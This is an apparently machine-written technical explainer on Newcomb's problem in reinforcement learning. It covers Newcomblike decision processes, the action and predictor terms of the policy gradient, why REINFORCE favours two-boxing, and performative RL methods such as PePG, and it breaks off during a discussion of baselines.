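# How policy-gradient and evolutionary methods choose when a predictor reads the policy

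## What changes when the environment can read an agent's policy?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In most current systems, a long list of numbers called parameters determines the policy, and training changes those numbers. Policy-gradient methods estimate which small change to the parameters would raise the average reward fastest, and make that change. Evolutionary methods try many slightly altered copies of the parameters and move towards the copies that scored well.

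Policy-gradient and evolutionary methods are usually used in environments that respond only to what the agent does. The position on a chessboard, for example, depends on the moves played, not on how likely the player was to make them. Other environments contain a predictor, which may be a person, a program or an institution, that uses information about the policy to set the payoffs before the agent acts. There, the policy with the highest average reward can be one that always takes the action that looks worse. Standard policy-gradient algorithms then train the agent away from that policy, while evolutionary algorithms do not.

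### Newcomb's problem

The best-known predictor environment is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player sees two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already examined the player. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

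| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that doing so pays $1,000 more in each column, and the player's choice can't change the money already in place. The argument for taking one box is that past players who did so mostly left with $1 million, while those who took both mostly left with $1,000.

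The two arguments conflict even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates the payoffs for a predictor that is right with probability R, whichever choice the player makes. Based on the predictor's record, the expected payoff is R × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 for two-boxing. At R = 0.9, these are $900,000 and $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R exceeds 0.5005.

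Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing. Neal, who defends two-boxing when the predictor is ordinary and imperfect, sees no consensus after 57 years of debate.

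### From Markov to Newcomblike decision processes

Reinforcement learning normally describes an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s, a) that gives the chances of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward rule R(s, a, s′). It also has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the agent runs a policy with parameters θ and receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its expected return is

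J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over all the chance events involved. Training is meant to raise J. For a choice between two actions a single parameter is enough: the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) turns any number θ into a probability p between 0 and 1, and raising θ raises p.

Neither T nor R takes the policy as an input. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption dualism, meaning that the agent affects its surroundings only through its actions and nothing else about it is visible from outside. The assumption holds for a program that plays chess or Go, but it fails when someone else can inspect the program's source code.

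*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) adds the agent's whole policy, π, as an argument to the transition and reward rules of a Markov decision process (MDP). In the resulting Newcomblike decision process (NDP), the transition rule is T(s, a, π) and the reward rule is R(s, a, s′, π). The payoff of an action can therefore depend on how likely the agent was to take it, and even on what the agent would have done in a state it never reaches. An MDP is the special case in which neither rule depends on π.

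Some familiar facts about MDPs do not carry over to NDPs. Every MDP has an optimal policy that never randomises, but in some NDPs, such as Death in Damascus, every optimal policy randomises. Which policy is optimal can also depend on the agent's starting state. In an MDP, the value of a state under an optimal policy equals the value of the best action available there. This is the Bellman optimality equation, the basis of many learning algorithms. It no longer holds in NDPs, and Newcomb's problem is a counterexample.

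### The problem in numbers

Bell and colleagues model Newcomb's problem as an NDP with one state and one decision. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. The predictor knows p but not which action the agent will draw, and it fills the opaque box with probability p. It could do this by running a copy of the agent once beforehand and filling the box if the copy takes one box. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. One-boxing then gives 10 with probability p and otherwise 0, while two-boxing gives 15 with probability p and otherwise 5.

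The action value q_π(a) is the expected reward of taking action a while the predictor responds to policy π. Here p describes the whole policy, so the two action values are

q(one) = 10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p

q(two) = 15 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 10p + 5.

The agent takes one box with probability p and both with probability 1 − p, which gives the expected return:

J = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

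| p | q(one) | q(two) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, two-boxing is worth exactly 5 more than one-boxing, yet J rises steadily with p and peaks at p = 1, where the agent always one-boxes. The return is J = 10p + 5(1 − p). If p rises by 0.1, the opaque box is full more often, which adds 1 to the average reward, and the agent takes the transparent box less often, which subtracts 0.5. One-boxing remains the best policy whenever a full opaque box is worth more than the transparent one.

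The bottom row also shows how the Bellman equation fails. The optimal policy earns 10 although an action worth 15 is available. In an MDP, switching to the better action would improve the policy. Here, an agent that always takes that action has the policy p = 0, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the return drops to 5.

The result does not depend on the small prizes. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, on free will, Aaronson did the same calculation with the original amounts after a student asked whether flipping a coin would get around the paradox. If the player one-boxes with probability p and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, the expected payoff is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is again highest at p = 1.

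### Scoring an action and scoring a policy

Two experiments on this environment give opposite advice, and neither contains a mistake.

Suppose an experimenter fixes the policy at p = 0.5 and runs it for 1,000 rounds, with the predictor responding to p = 0.5 throughout. The agent takes one box in about 500 rounds, averaging 5 per round, and both boxes in the rest, averaging 10. Judging by these averages, two-boxing is the better action.

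Suppose the experimenter runs two policies for 1,000 rounds each, one with p = 0.4 and one with p = 0.6, and lets the predictor respond to each. The averages are about 7 and 8. Based on these averages, the agent should one-box more.

Sorting rewards by action compares rounds in which the predictor faced the same policy, so the chance of a full box is the same for both actions and cancels out. If rewards are sorted by policy instead, the comparison includes any difference in that chance. In an MDP, both comparisons favour the same behaviour. For example, if the predictor ignored the agent and filled the box half the time, one-boxing would always be worth 5 and two-boxing 10. A policy that one-boxes with probability p would return 10 − 5p, so both comparisons would favour two-boxing. They conflict when the predictor reads the policy only because the action values then change with p.

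*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the same distinction in terms of randomised trials. An experimenter can randomly assign actions to agents, in a way no predictor could have foreseen, and measure the causal effect of an action. Or the experimenter can randomly assign decision rules and measure the effect of having a rule, including how predictors respond to it.

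### What the decision theories advise

Decision theorists have developed several standards for judging choices, and these standards differ on which choice is best in predictor environments. A learning algorithm is a procedure that changes parameters, so it takes a proof or an experiment to show whether a given algorithm learns to make the choices that are best by a given standard.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Because the agent's act does not cause the prediction, the probability of a full box, c, is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth 10c and two-boxing 10c + 5, so under CDT the agent should take both boxes whatever the value of c.

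Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected reward conditional on its choosing that act. In the formulas given by Everitt and colleagues, EDT differs from CDT only in how it weights each hidden state s of the world. CDT uses the state's probability P(s), while EDT uses P(s | a), its probability given the act a. An agent that settles firmly on one-boxing learns that its policy is p = 1 and expects 10, while one that settles on two-boxing learns that p = 0 and expects 5, so EDT favours one-boxing. Neal reports that EDT also gives p = 1 and CDT p = 0 in Aaronson's version.

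The evidential verdict depends on the choice being informative. If the agent already knows its p for certain, the action it draws gives no further evidence about the box, and conditioning on the action gives 10p against 10p + 5, as in CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a related argument by the philosopher Ellery Eells. He argued that human players who know the beliefs and desires behind their choice get no extra evidence about the prediction from the choice itself. Critics reply that many players lack such self-knowledge.

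Updateless evaluation compares policies from the standpoint the agent held before it observed anything, and the agent then follows the best one. In the numerical example the agent observes nothing before it acts, so updateless evaluation picks the p with the highest J, which is p = 1. It differs from EDT when the agent sees something first. In a variant that MacDermott and colleagues discuss, both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing the million. An evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes, since its choice is no longer evidence about their contents. An updateless agent takes only the second, because a policy of doing so makes a full box likely.

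A policy is ratifiable if it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest action value, given that the predictor has read that policy. Always one-boxing (p = 1) is not ratifiable, because two-boxing is then worth 15 and one-boxing 10. No mixture is ratifiable either, because both actions would need the same value and two-boxing is always worth 5 more. The only ratifiable policy is to always two-box (p = 0), since two-boxing is then worth 5 and one-boxing 0. This policy also has the lowest return in the example.

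The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability into evidential decision theory to bring its advice into line with CDT's, and philosophers still dispute whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. Bell and colleagues prove that every NDP whose transitions and rewards vary continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy. They also prove that learners which estimate action values and increasingly pick the highest-valued action can settle only on ratifiable policies, provided their estimates become accurate. A ratifiable policy can still be a good one, as in Death in Damascus, where the only ratifiable policy is also optimal.

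### Where such environments occur

Neal argues that real people could face Newcomb's problem, though some philosophers regard it as pure fiction. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, who wrote that it has never faced a real person and never will. Neal replies that a modestly accurate predictor needs no special powers. It could sort players into categories, such as by education or medical history, and predict that each will choose as most people in the same category have chosen before. Near-perfect prediction of a human being, in Neal's view, would require simulating the person's thoughts.

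Software is easier to predict than people because anyone with a copy of a program can run it and watch what it does. Bell and colleagues observe that even a predictor that can't read the exact action probabilities off the source code can estimate them by running the program repeatedly. They expect payoffs to vary smoothly with the policy under such a predictor, so they work mainly with continuous NDPs.

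Bell and colleagues' main practical example is driving. In a hypothetical test, a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, and other drivers, who don't know which it picked, treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so the test supports careful driving. The manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, and people find out. Drivers who know that a car will yield cut it off more often and refuse it right of way. Journeys become much longer than the test suggested, and part of the safety benefit disappears. They point to reports of human drivers bullying timid autonomous cars in this way. Yielding corresponds to two-boxing here because it is the better action on any given day, but other drivers treat a car worse when they know it will yield.

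The test was flawed because it scored actions while the other drivers' expectations stayed fixed. A fairer test would have released cars with different known driving styles in different cities and compared the results.

Recommendation systems are a second case. Many users have a rough idea of how these systems work and choose accordingly. Someone may skip a cat video they would enjoy because they expect to be shown many more afterwards. Whether a recommendation succeeds then depends on the system's policy as well as the item shown. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) adds markets and institutions that form expectations about an agent and act on them.

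Game theory already models some of these situations. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it, much as drivers respond to the known style of a self-driving car. But game theory assumes that the second player responds in the best possible way. Bell and colleagues doubt that drivers do this, because drivers have simplified ideas of how the cars behave and reason badly about rare, serious events such as crashes. An NDP allows any response to the policy.

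None of these cases is as purely Newcomblike as the two-box problem. Bell and colleagues estimate that most practical settings are only partly Newcomblike. For example, nearly everything around a self-driving car reacts to what the car does, and only a small part reacts to what people believe about the car. How much that part matters depends on the stakes. In the numerical example, a full opaque box is worth twice as much as the transparent one. If the full opaque box were worth less than 5, two-boxing would be the best policy as well as the best action.

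## Why does the exact gradient of expected return favour one-boxing?

When a predictor reads the policy, changing the agent's parameters affects the expected return through both the agent's action and the prediction. The exact gradient includes both effects. In Newcomb's problem they have opposite signs, and the effect through the prediction is larger when the predictor is reliable.

### The action term and the predictor term

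For a single decision, the expected return is the weighted average of the action values:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) q_π(a).

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule of calculus splits the gradient into two sums:

∇J = Σ ∇π_θ(a) q_π(a) + Σ π_θ(a) ∇q_π(a).

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the parameters θ. The sum containing ∇π, the action term, measures the effect of changing the action probabilities while the prediction stays fixed, and the sum containing ∇q, the predictor term, measures the effect of changing the prediction while those probabilities stay fixed. If the environment ignores the policy, the action values of a single decision do not change with θ, so the action term is the whole gradient.

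In the numerical example (10 for a full opaque box, 5 for the transparent one), raising p, the probability of one-boxing, makes two-boxing less likely by the same amount. Per unit of p, the action term is therefore

q(one) − q(two) = 10p − (10p + 5) = −5.

Both action values rise by 10 per unit of p, so the predictor term is

p × 10 + (1 − p) × 10 = +10.

The sum is +5, which is the slope of J = 5 + 5p. With Nozick's original amounts, the action term is −$1,000 and the predictor term is +$1,000,000.

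The predictor term is smaller when the predictor is unreliable. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent, then predicts the copy's choice with probability R and the opposite choice otherwise. The box is then full with probability Rp + (1 − R)(1 − p), which rises by 2R − 1 per unit of p. The predictor term falls to 10(2R − 1), while the action term stays at −5, so the exact gradient favours one-boxing only if R exceeds 0.75. With the original amounts the threshold is 0.5005, which matches Neal's comparison of expected payoffs.

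### From probabilities to parameters

Training adjusts θ, which determines p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so multiplying each term of the gradient with respect to p by p(1 − p) gives the corresponding term of the gradient with respect to θ.

| p | Action term | Predictor term | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | −0.45 | +0.90 | +0.45 |
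| 0.5 | −1.25 | +2.50 | +1.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.45 | +0.90 | +0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.05 |

The conversion changes the speed of learning but not its direction. Suppose an agent starts at θ = 0, where p = 0.5, and adds the exact gradient to θ at each step. In the first three steps, p rises to about 0.78, 0.89 and 0.93. It keeps approaching 1, which means always one-boxing, but more and more slowly. If the agent added only the action term, p would fall to about 0.22, 0.11 and 0.07. The usual sampled policy gradients leave out the predictor term, as the next section explains.

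Larger systems use the softmax formula, which has one parameter for each action and makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its parameter. With two actions, p depends only on the difference between the parameters. Raising the one-boxing parameter increases p at the rate p(1 − p), and raising the two-boxing parameter decreases p at the same rate.

### When the predictor draws from the policy

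The example belongs to a wider class of problems in which the predictor draws its prediction from the agent's own policy. A matrix A can hold the rewards, with a row for each action and a column for each prediction. For Newcomb's problem,

A = [[10, 0], [15, 5]].

If π is the list of action probabilities, here (p, 1 − p), the action values are Aπ and the expected return is

J = πᵀAπ.

The policy appears twice in this formula, once for the action and once for the prediction. Differentiating gives

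∇J = (A + Aᵀ)π,

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The action term is Aπ and the predictor term is Aᵀπ. Each entry of Aᵀπ is the average reward the agent receives when the predictor makes a particular prediction.

At p = 0.5, Aπ is (5, 10), so two-boxing is ahead by 5. Aᵀπ is (12.5, 2.5), because the agent averages 12.5 when the predictor expects one-boxing and 2.5 when it expects two-boxing. The sum of the two vectors is (17.5, 12.5), which puts one-boxing ahead by 5. Only the difference between the entries matters, because raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount.

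If A is symmetric (A = Aᵀ), the exact gradient is 2Aπ, which is twice the action term. For example, in a coordination game that Bell and colleagues describe, two players who follow the same policy each receive 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If p is the probability of choosing a, the action term is 3p − 1 and the exact gradient is 6p − 2. Both favour a when p is above 1/3 and b when it is below.

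Newcomb's matrix is not symmetric, because two-boxing after a prediction of one-boxing pays 15, while one-boxing after a prediction of two-boxing pays 0. Since the action and the prediction are independent draws from the same policy, each mismatch has probability p(1 − p). Replacing both payoffs with their average, 7.5, therefore leaves J unchanged for every p. In the altered matrix, [[10, 7.5], [7.5, 5]], one-boxing pays 2.5 more whichever prediction was made, so even the action term favours it.

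The same holds for any matrix. The expected return depends only on the symmetric part, (A + Aᵀ)/2, and the exact gradient is twice the action term for that part. The action term for the original matrix also includes the difference between the mismatched payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, this difference contributes −7.5, which changes the action term from +2.5 to −5. The original matrix also describes a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who follows the agent's own policy, with one-boxing as cooperation.

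### Decisions over many steps

Over many steps, a policy can change which states the agent reaches as well as the reward it receives in each. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) introduced performative reinforcement learning, the study of such problems, in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, first posted in December 2025, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bank whose approval rate shifts the average credit score of later applicants. They credit Bell and colleagues with the first model in which transitions and rewards depend on the policy.

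Researchers in this field distinguish two goals. A performatively optimal policy has the highest expected return once the environment has responded to it. A performatively stable policy has the highest expected return in the environment it produces, with that environment held fixed. For a single decision, a policy is stable exactly when it is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing is therefore optimal and always two-boxing is stable.

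Mandal and colleagues look for stable policies by repeated retraining. They deploy a policy, find the best policy for the resulting environment, deploy that one, and repeat. They add a regulariser, which penalises extreme solutions, to make the process converge. Without it, retraining in Newcomb's problem would reach two-boxing in one round, because two-boxing is the best policy for any fixed chance that the box is full. Basu and colleagues aim for the optimal policy rather than a stable one.

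Their performative policy gradient theorem extends the split to many steps. Write T_π(s′ | s, a) for the transition probabilities and R_π(s, a) for the expected rewards under policy π. An episode's probability is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each action and each transition. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which can be differentiated piece by piece. If G is the episode's total discounted reward, the result is

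∇J = E[G × Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)] + E[G × Σₜ ∇log T_π(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] + E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇R_π(sₜ, aₜ)].

The part with ∇log π is the action term, and the parts with ∇log T and ∇R together form the predictor term. In an ordinary MDP, the transition probabilities do not contain θ, so they drop out of the gradient, as the derivation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. This lets ordinary policy-gradient methods improve a policy without a model of the environment. The ∇R part also vanishes, because the reward does not contain θ either.

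Newcomb's problem fits the theorem in two ways. If the rewards are the averages 10p and 10p + 5, the ∇R part supplies the whole predictor term of +10. Or the box's contents can be the next state, which the agent sees only after choosing. Raising p then makes "full" more likely and "empty" less likely at the same rate, which contributes 10 − 0 = 10 for one-boxing and 15 − 5 = 10 for two-boxing. In this case, the ∇log T part supplies the +10.

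The weight on ∇log T must vary with the state the agent reaches. Basu and colleagues state their theorem with the advantage as the weight. The advantage usually means the value of an action minus the average value of the state. That difference is the same whichever state comes next, so the transition part would always average to zero, because the probabilities of all next states sum to 1 and their changes cancel. In the Newcomb example, one-boxing would contribute 10p − 10p = 0 instead of 10. The algorithm that Basu and colleagues build on the theorem avoids this problem because it uses the reward collected in each sampled episode.

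In each iteration, the algorithm, PePG, runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the rewards. It subtracts an estimate of the average return to reduce noise and uses the results as weights on ∇log π and ∇log T. It then adds ∇R, moves the parameters in the direction of the total, and updates its estimate of the average return.

### How strong the guarantees are

For their convergence proof, Basu and colleagues assume bounded rewards, softmax policies and finite numbers of states and actions. They also assume that a small change in the policy causes at most a proportionally small change in the transitions and rewards, and in their derivatives.

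Even in Newcomb's problem, the gradient can fail to favour one-boxing if the predictor's response to the policy isn't smooth. Suppose the predictor fills the box only when p, the probability of one-boxing, is at least 0.5. The expected return is then 5(1 − p) below that threshold and 10 + 5(1 − p) from the threshold upwards. Its slope is −5 on both sides, so the gradient favours two-boxing everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. The best policy is p = 0.5, which earns 12.5, but below the threshold the gradient points away from it.

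Mandal (2026) objects in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that assumptions of this kind are hard to verify. They can fail when other agents switch abruptly to a new best response.

Under these assumptions, Basu and colleagues prove that the best policy found during training comes within a certain distance of the optimum. Part of this distance shrinks with further training, but another part does not. The leftover part is at least

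(1 + C) × (L_R + L_T × R_max) / (1 − γ)².

R_max is the largest possible reward, and L_R and L_T measure how strongly rewards and transitions depend on the policy. C is at least 1 and is larger when the current policy rarely visits situations that matter under the optimal policy.

The leftover can be very large. At γ = 0.9 and C = 1, it is 200 × (L_R + L_T × R_max). Returns at that discount lie between −10 × R_max and +10 × R_max, so no policy can fall short of the best by more than 20 × R_max. The guarantee is therefore informative only if L_R + L_T × R_max is below a tenth of R_max, meaning the environment responds only weakly to the policy. The theorem is weaker than convergence to performatively optimal policies, which is how Basu and colleagues describe their result. They note that the leftover disappears if the environment's response fades over time.

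The exact gradient can be correct even when the guarantee is weak. In the Newcomb example, the leftover is larger than the entire range of J, yet following the exact gradient leads to one-boxing from any starting point with p strictly between 0 and 1, because J is a straight line in p. In other problems, J can have several peaks, and the exact gradient may lead to a lower one.

Chen and Huang (2025) published a stronger guarantee in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, two months before PePG appeared. They add a bonus for randomness, called an entropy regulariser, and prove that their method can get as close as desired to the policy that is best when the bonus is counted. The proof requires smoothness, regular visits to every state, and a bonus that is large compared with the environment's response to the policy.

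The bonus also changes which policy is best. If its strength is λ, the best policy in the Newcomb example has p = 1/(1 + e^(−5/λ)), which is about 0.993 for λ = 1 and 0.73 for λ = 5. A strong bonus therefore makes the optimum easier to find by moving it away from pure one-boxing.

### The gridworld experiment

Basu and colleagues tested PePG on an 8 × 8 grid, a task that Mandal and colleagues designed. Two agents steer a single figure towards a goal. The learner proposes a direction, and the second agent accepts or overrides it. The second agent plays the role of the predictor because it takes the learner's policy into account before choosing its responses. It works from an altered map in which each cell matches the learner's with probability 0.7. The penalty is 0.5 for a hazard cell and 0.05 for each override, and other cells carry amounts of 0.01 or 0.02.

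Each method trained for 1,000 rounds of 100 episodes, with 20 random seeds. PePG reached an average return of about 18, and a version with an entropy bonus reached about 11. The retraining method of Mandal and colleagues stayed near 0, and a newer retraining method that reuses data from earlier deployments showed no notable improvement. The policies from Mandal and colleagues' method hardly changed between rounds, so it had found a stable policy with a low return.

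The ranking fits the theory, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The experiment used γ = 0.9, and at that discount costs or rewards of at most 0.55 per step cannot add up to more than 5.5, so the reported 18 must be on some other scale. The gridworld was also the only test environment, and Basu and colleagues call for more varied ones.

### What the learner needs to know

To compute the predictor term, a learner must know how transitions and rewards would change if its policy changed, and it cannot learn this from data collected under a single policy. Suppose an agent with p = 0.5 plays 1,000 rounds and finds the box full about 500 times. Either a predictor that draws from the policy or one that ignores it and tosses a coin would produce a record like this. The exact gradient is +5 per unit of p with the first predictor and −5 with the second, and the learner cannot determine from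 those rounds which is correct.

If the learner knows that the predictor samples from the learner's policy, it can treat the prediction as, in effect, a second action by that policy. It can infer the prediction from its reward and compute ∇log π for both the prediction and its own action. The sum of these two terms, multiplied by the reward, equals the exact gradient on average. At p = 0.5, for example, the derivative of log π with respect to p is +2 for one-boxing and −2 for two-boxing. When action and prediction are both one-boxing, the round contributes 10 × 4 = 40. When both are two-boxing, it contributes 5 × (−4) = −20. Mismatched rounds contribute nothing because the two terms cancel. The four cases are equally likely, so the average is 20/4 = 5.

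Basu and colleagues work out another case in which the derivatives can be computed, because they assume formulas for how rewards and transitions depend on the policy. Rewards rise in proportion to the policy's parameters, within limits, and transition probabilities follow a specified exponential formula. But a learner has no such formula for how drivers, shoppers or markets respond to a policy. Chen and Huang point out that, in general, the exact gradient contains derivatives of transitions and rewards that the learner does not know. They avoid computing these derivatives by scoring pairs of slightly altered policies, much as evolution strategies do.

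A learner can also try to estimate the response from experience with several policies. *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, 2026) develops such a method for designing a system and its controller together. In the paper's test problem, the design is the placement of drones in a communication network, and the policy routes messages between them. A neural network learns to predict future costs from the state, the action and the design. Differentiating this network with respect to the design gives the part of the gradient that an ordinary policy-gradient method lacks. The total cost of the resulting designs differed by about 0.56% on average from that of designs produced by a method with full knowledge of the system.

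The formula carries over to predictor environments if the policy's parameters take the place of the design. The learner must then estimate how the environment responds to changes in those parameters, which is much harder because a large neural network may have billions of them, while a drone's position is only a few numbers. The task is easier if the response depends on a simple summary of the policy, such as the bank's approval rate. The learner then needs to estimate only how the environment responds to that one number, and it can calculate how the number depends on the policy's parameters.

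Even then, the learner must deploy different policies and wait for others to notice. In Basu and colleagues' loan example, the average credit score moves only part of the way towards its new level in each period. A bank that measured the effect of a new approval rate after one period would therefore underestimate the predictor term.

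## Why do REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO learn to take both boxes?

REINFORCE and its successors PPO and GRPO, the standard policy-gradient algorithms, use only the actions the agent took, the rewards it received and its action probabilities. They don't estimate how the environment will respond to a new policy, which would take information that most learners lack, so they leave out the predictor term. This makes no difference in an ordinary environment, where that term is zero. In Newcomb's problem it leaves only the action term, which favours taking both boxes at every value of p between 0 and 1.

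### The log-derivative trick

Ronald Williams introduced REINFORCE in 1992 to estimate the gradient of expected reward from experience. If the action values q(a) do not depend on θ, the gradient for a single decision is Σ ∇π_θ(a) q(a). An agent can't observe this sum directly, because it runs over all actions and each round shows the reward of only one.

The derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇log π_θ(a) equals ∇π_θ(a) divided by π_θ(a). Replacing ∇π_θ(a) with π_θ(a) ∇log π_θ(a) turns the sum into an average over the actions the agent really takes:

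Σ ∇π_θ(a) q(a) = Σ π_θ(a) q(a) ∇log π_θ(a) = E[r ∇log π_θ(a)].

Here r is the agent's reward. Statisticians call ∇log π_θ(a) the score, hence the name "score-function estimator". The learner runs a batch of rounds, multiplies each reward by the score of the action that earned it, averages the products and adds a multiple of that average to θ.

In the one-parameter example, the score is 1 − p for one-boxing and −p for two-boxing. At p = 0.9, a reward of 10 contributes +1 to the gradient estimate if the agent one-boxes and −9 if it two-boxes. Each two-boxing sample gets nine times the weight because two-boxing is sampled a ninth as often.

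In 2000, Richard Sutton and colleagues published a proof of the policy gradient theorem, which extends the method to many steps. The gradient is then proportional to the average of q_π(s, a) ∇log π_θ(a | s) over the states and actions the agent encounters. Changing θ also changes how often the agent reaches each state, but the learner doesn't have to differentiate those frequencies.

### The step that removes the predictor

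A round of Newcomb's problem involves two chance events, the prediction y and the action a. Let c_θ(y) be the probability of prediction y. The two draws are independent, so the pair has probability c_θ(y) π_θ(a). The log-derivative trick, applied to the pair, gives

∇J = E[r ∇log c_θ(y)] + E[r ∇log π_θ(a)].

The usual derivation assumes that the environment's probabilities do not depend on θ, so it drops the term E[r ∇log c_θ(y)] as zero. This is correct if a coin toss fills the box, but not if the predictor fills it with probability p. At p = 0.9, the dropped term is +0.90 and the rest of the gradient is −0.45, so REINFORCE moves θ down even though the exact gradient is +0.45. Chen and Huang observe that most work in reinforcement learning ignores how the deployed policy affects the environment.

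The estimator does count any effect the policy has on reward through the agent's actions. Suppose an agent plays twice in one episode, and the predictor fills the second opaque box only if the agent took one box in the first round. One-boxing in the first round then lowers the immediate reward by 5 and raises the later reward by 10. REINFORCE credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so with mild discounting it would learn to one-box in the first round and two-box in the second. In the single-round problem, the box's contents depend on p, which no action changes during the round.

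### One batch at p = 0.9

In this example, an agent plays 100 rounds at p = 0.9, and every outcome occurs exactly as often as its probability implies. All the rounds use the same parameters, so the chance of a full box is 0.9 whichever action the agent draws.

| Action | Box | Rounds | Reward per round | Score | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Full | 81 | 10 | +0.1 | +81 |
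| One box | Empty | 9 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Both boxes | Full | 9 | 15 | −0.9 | −121.5 |
| Both boxes | Empty | 1 | 5 | −0.9 | −4.5 |

The contributions add up to −45, or −0.45 per round. One-boxing rounds average 9 and two-boxing rounds 14, and the update makes two-boxing more likely. If the learner adds the whole estimate to θ each time, p and the expected return fall together:

| Updates | p | Average for one box | Average for both | J |
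|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 9.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 9.26 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.77 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 6.29 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 5.59 |

In every batch, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. Only a comparison between batches would show the reward that two-boxing loses, and REINFORCE doesn't compare batches. Two-boxing would still lead by 5 if the predictor ran one copy of the agent and used the result for the whole batch. One-boxing would earn 10 and two-boxing 15 in a batch with full boxes, and they would earn 0 and 5 in a batch with empty ones.

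The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, also shows why one-boxing gets no credit for the full boxes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language model training. If an update multiplies the probability of each sample by a weight, and the weights average 1, then the frequency of a fixed trait changes by the covariance between the weight and the trait, which measures how much the two vary together. Here the trait is one-boxing. If each action's weight were its average reward divided by the overall average, one-boxing's weight would be 9/9.5, and p would fall from 0.9 to about 0.85. The predictor's favorable forecasts add 9 to the average reward of both actions, so they contribute nothing to the covariance between reward and one-boxing.

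A small batch can raise p by chance, even though the average update lowers it. At p = 0.9, about 35% of ten-round batches contain only one-boxing. Every score in such a batch is +0.1 and no reward is negative, so REINFORCE raises p unless the opaque box was empty in every round.

### Baselines, clipping and group averages

Most implementations reduce this noise by subtracting a number, called a baseline, from every reward. For a baseline b that doesn't depend on the sampled action, the subtraction changes the expected update by

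b × Σ π_θ(a) ∇log π_θ(a) = b × Σ ∇π_θ(a) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. In the batch of 100, the average reward of 9.5 is a natural baseline. One-boxing rounds then average −0.5 and two-boxing rounds +4.5, and the estimate is still −0.45.

Using an earlier policy's average reward as the baseline doesn't help either. Suppose p has just risen from 0.8 to 0.9, which raises J from 9 to 9.5. Rewards in the new batch then exceed the baseline by 0.5 on average, but this surplus is added to the advantages of both actions. One-boxing is sampled nine times as often, but the surplus on each one-boxing sample moves θ only a ninth as far as it does on a two-boxing sample, and in the opposite direction, so the two effects cancel on average.

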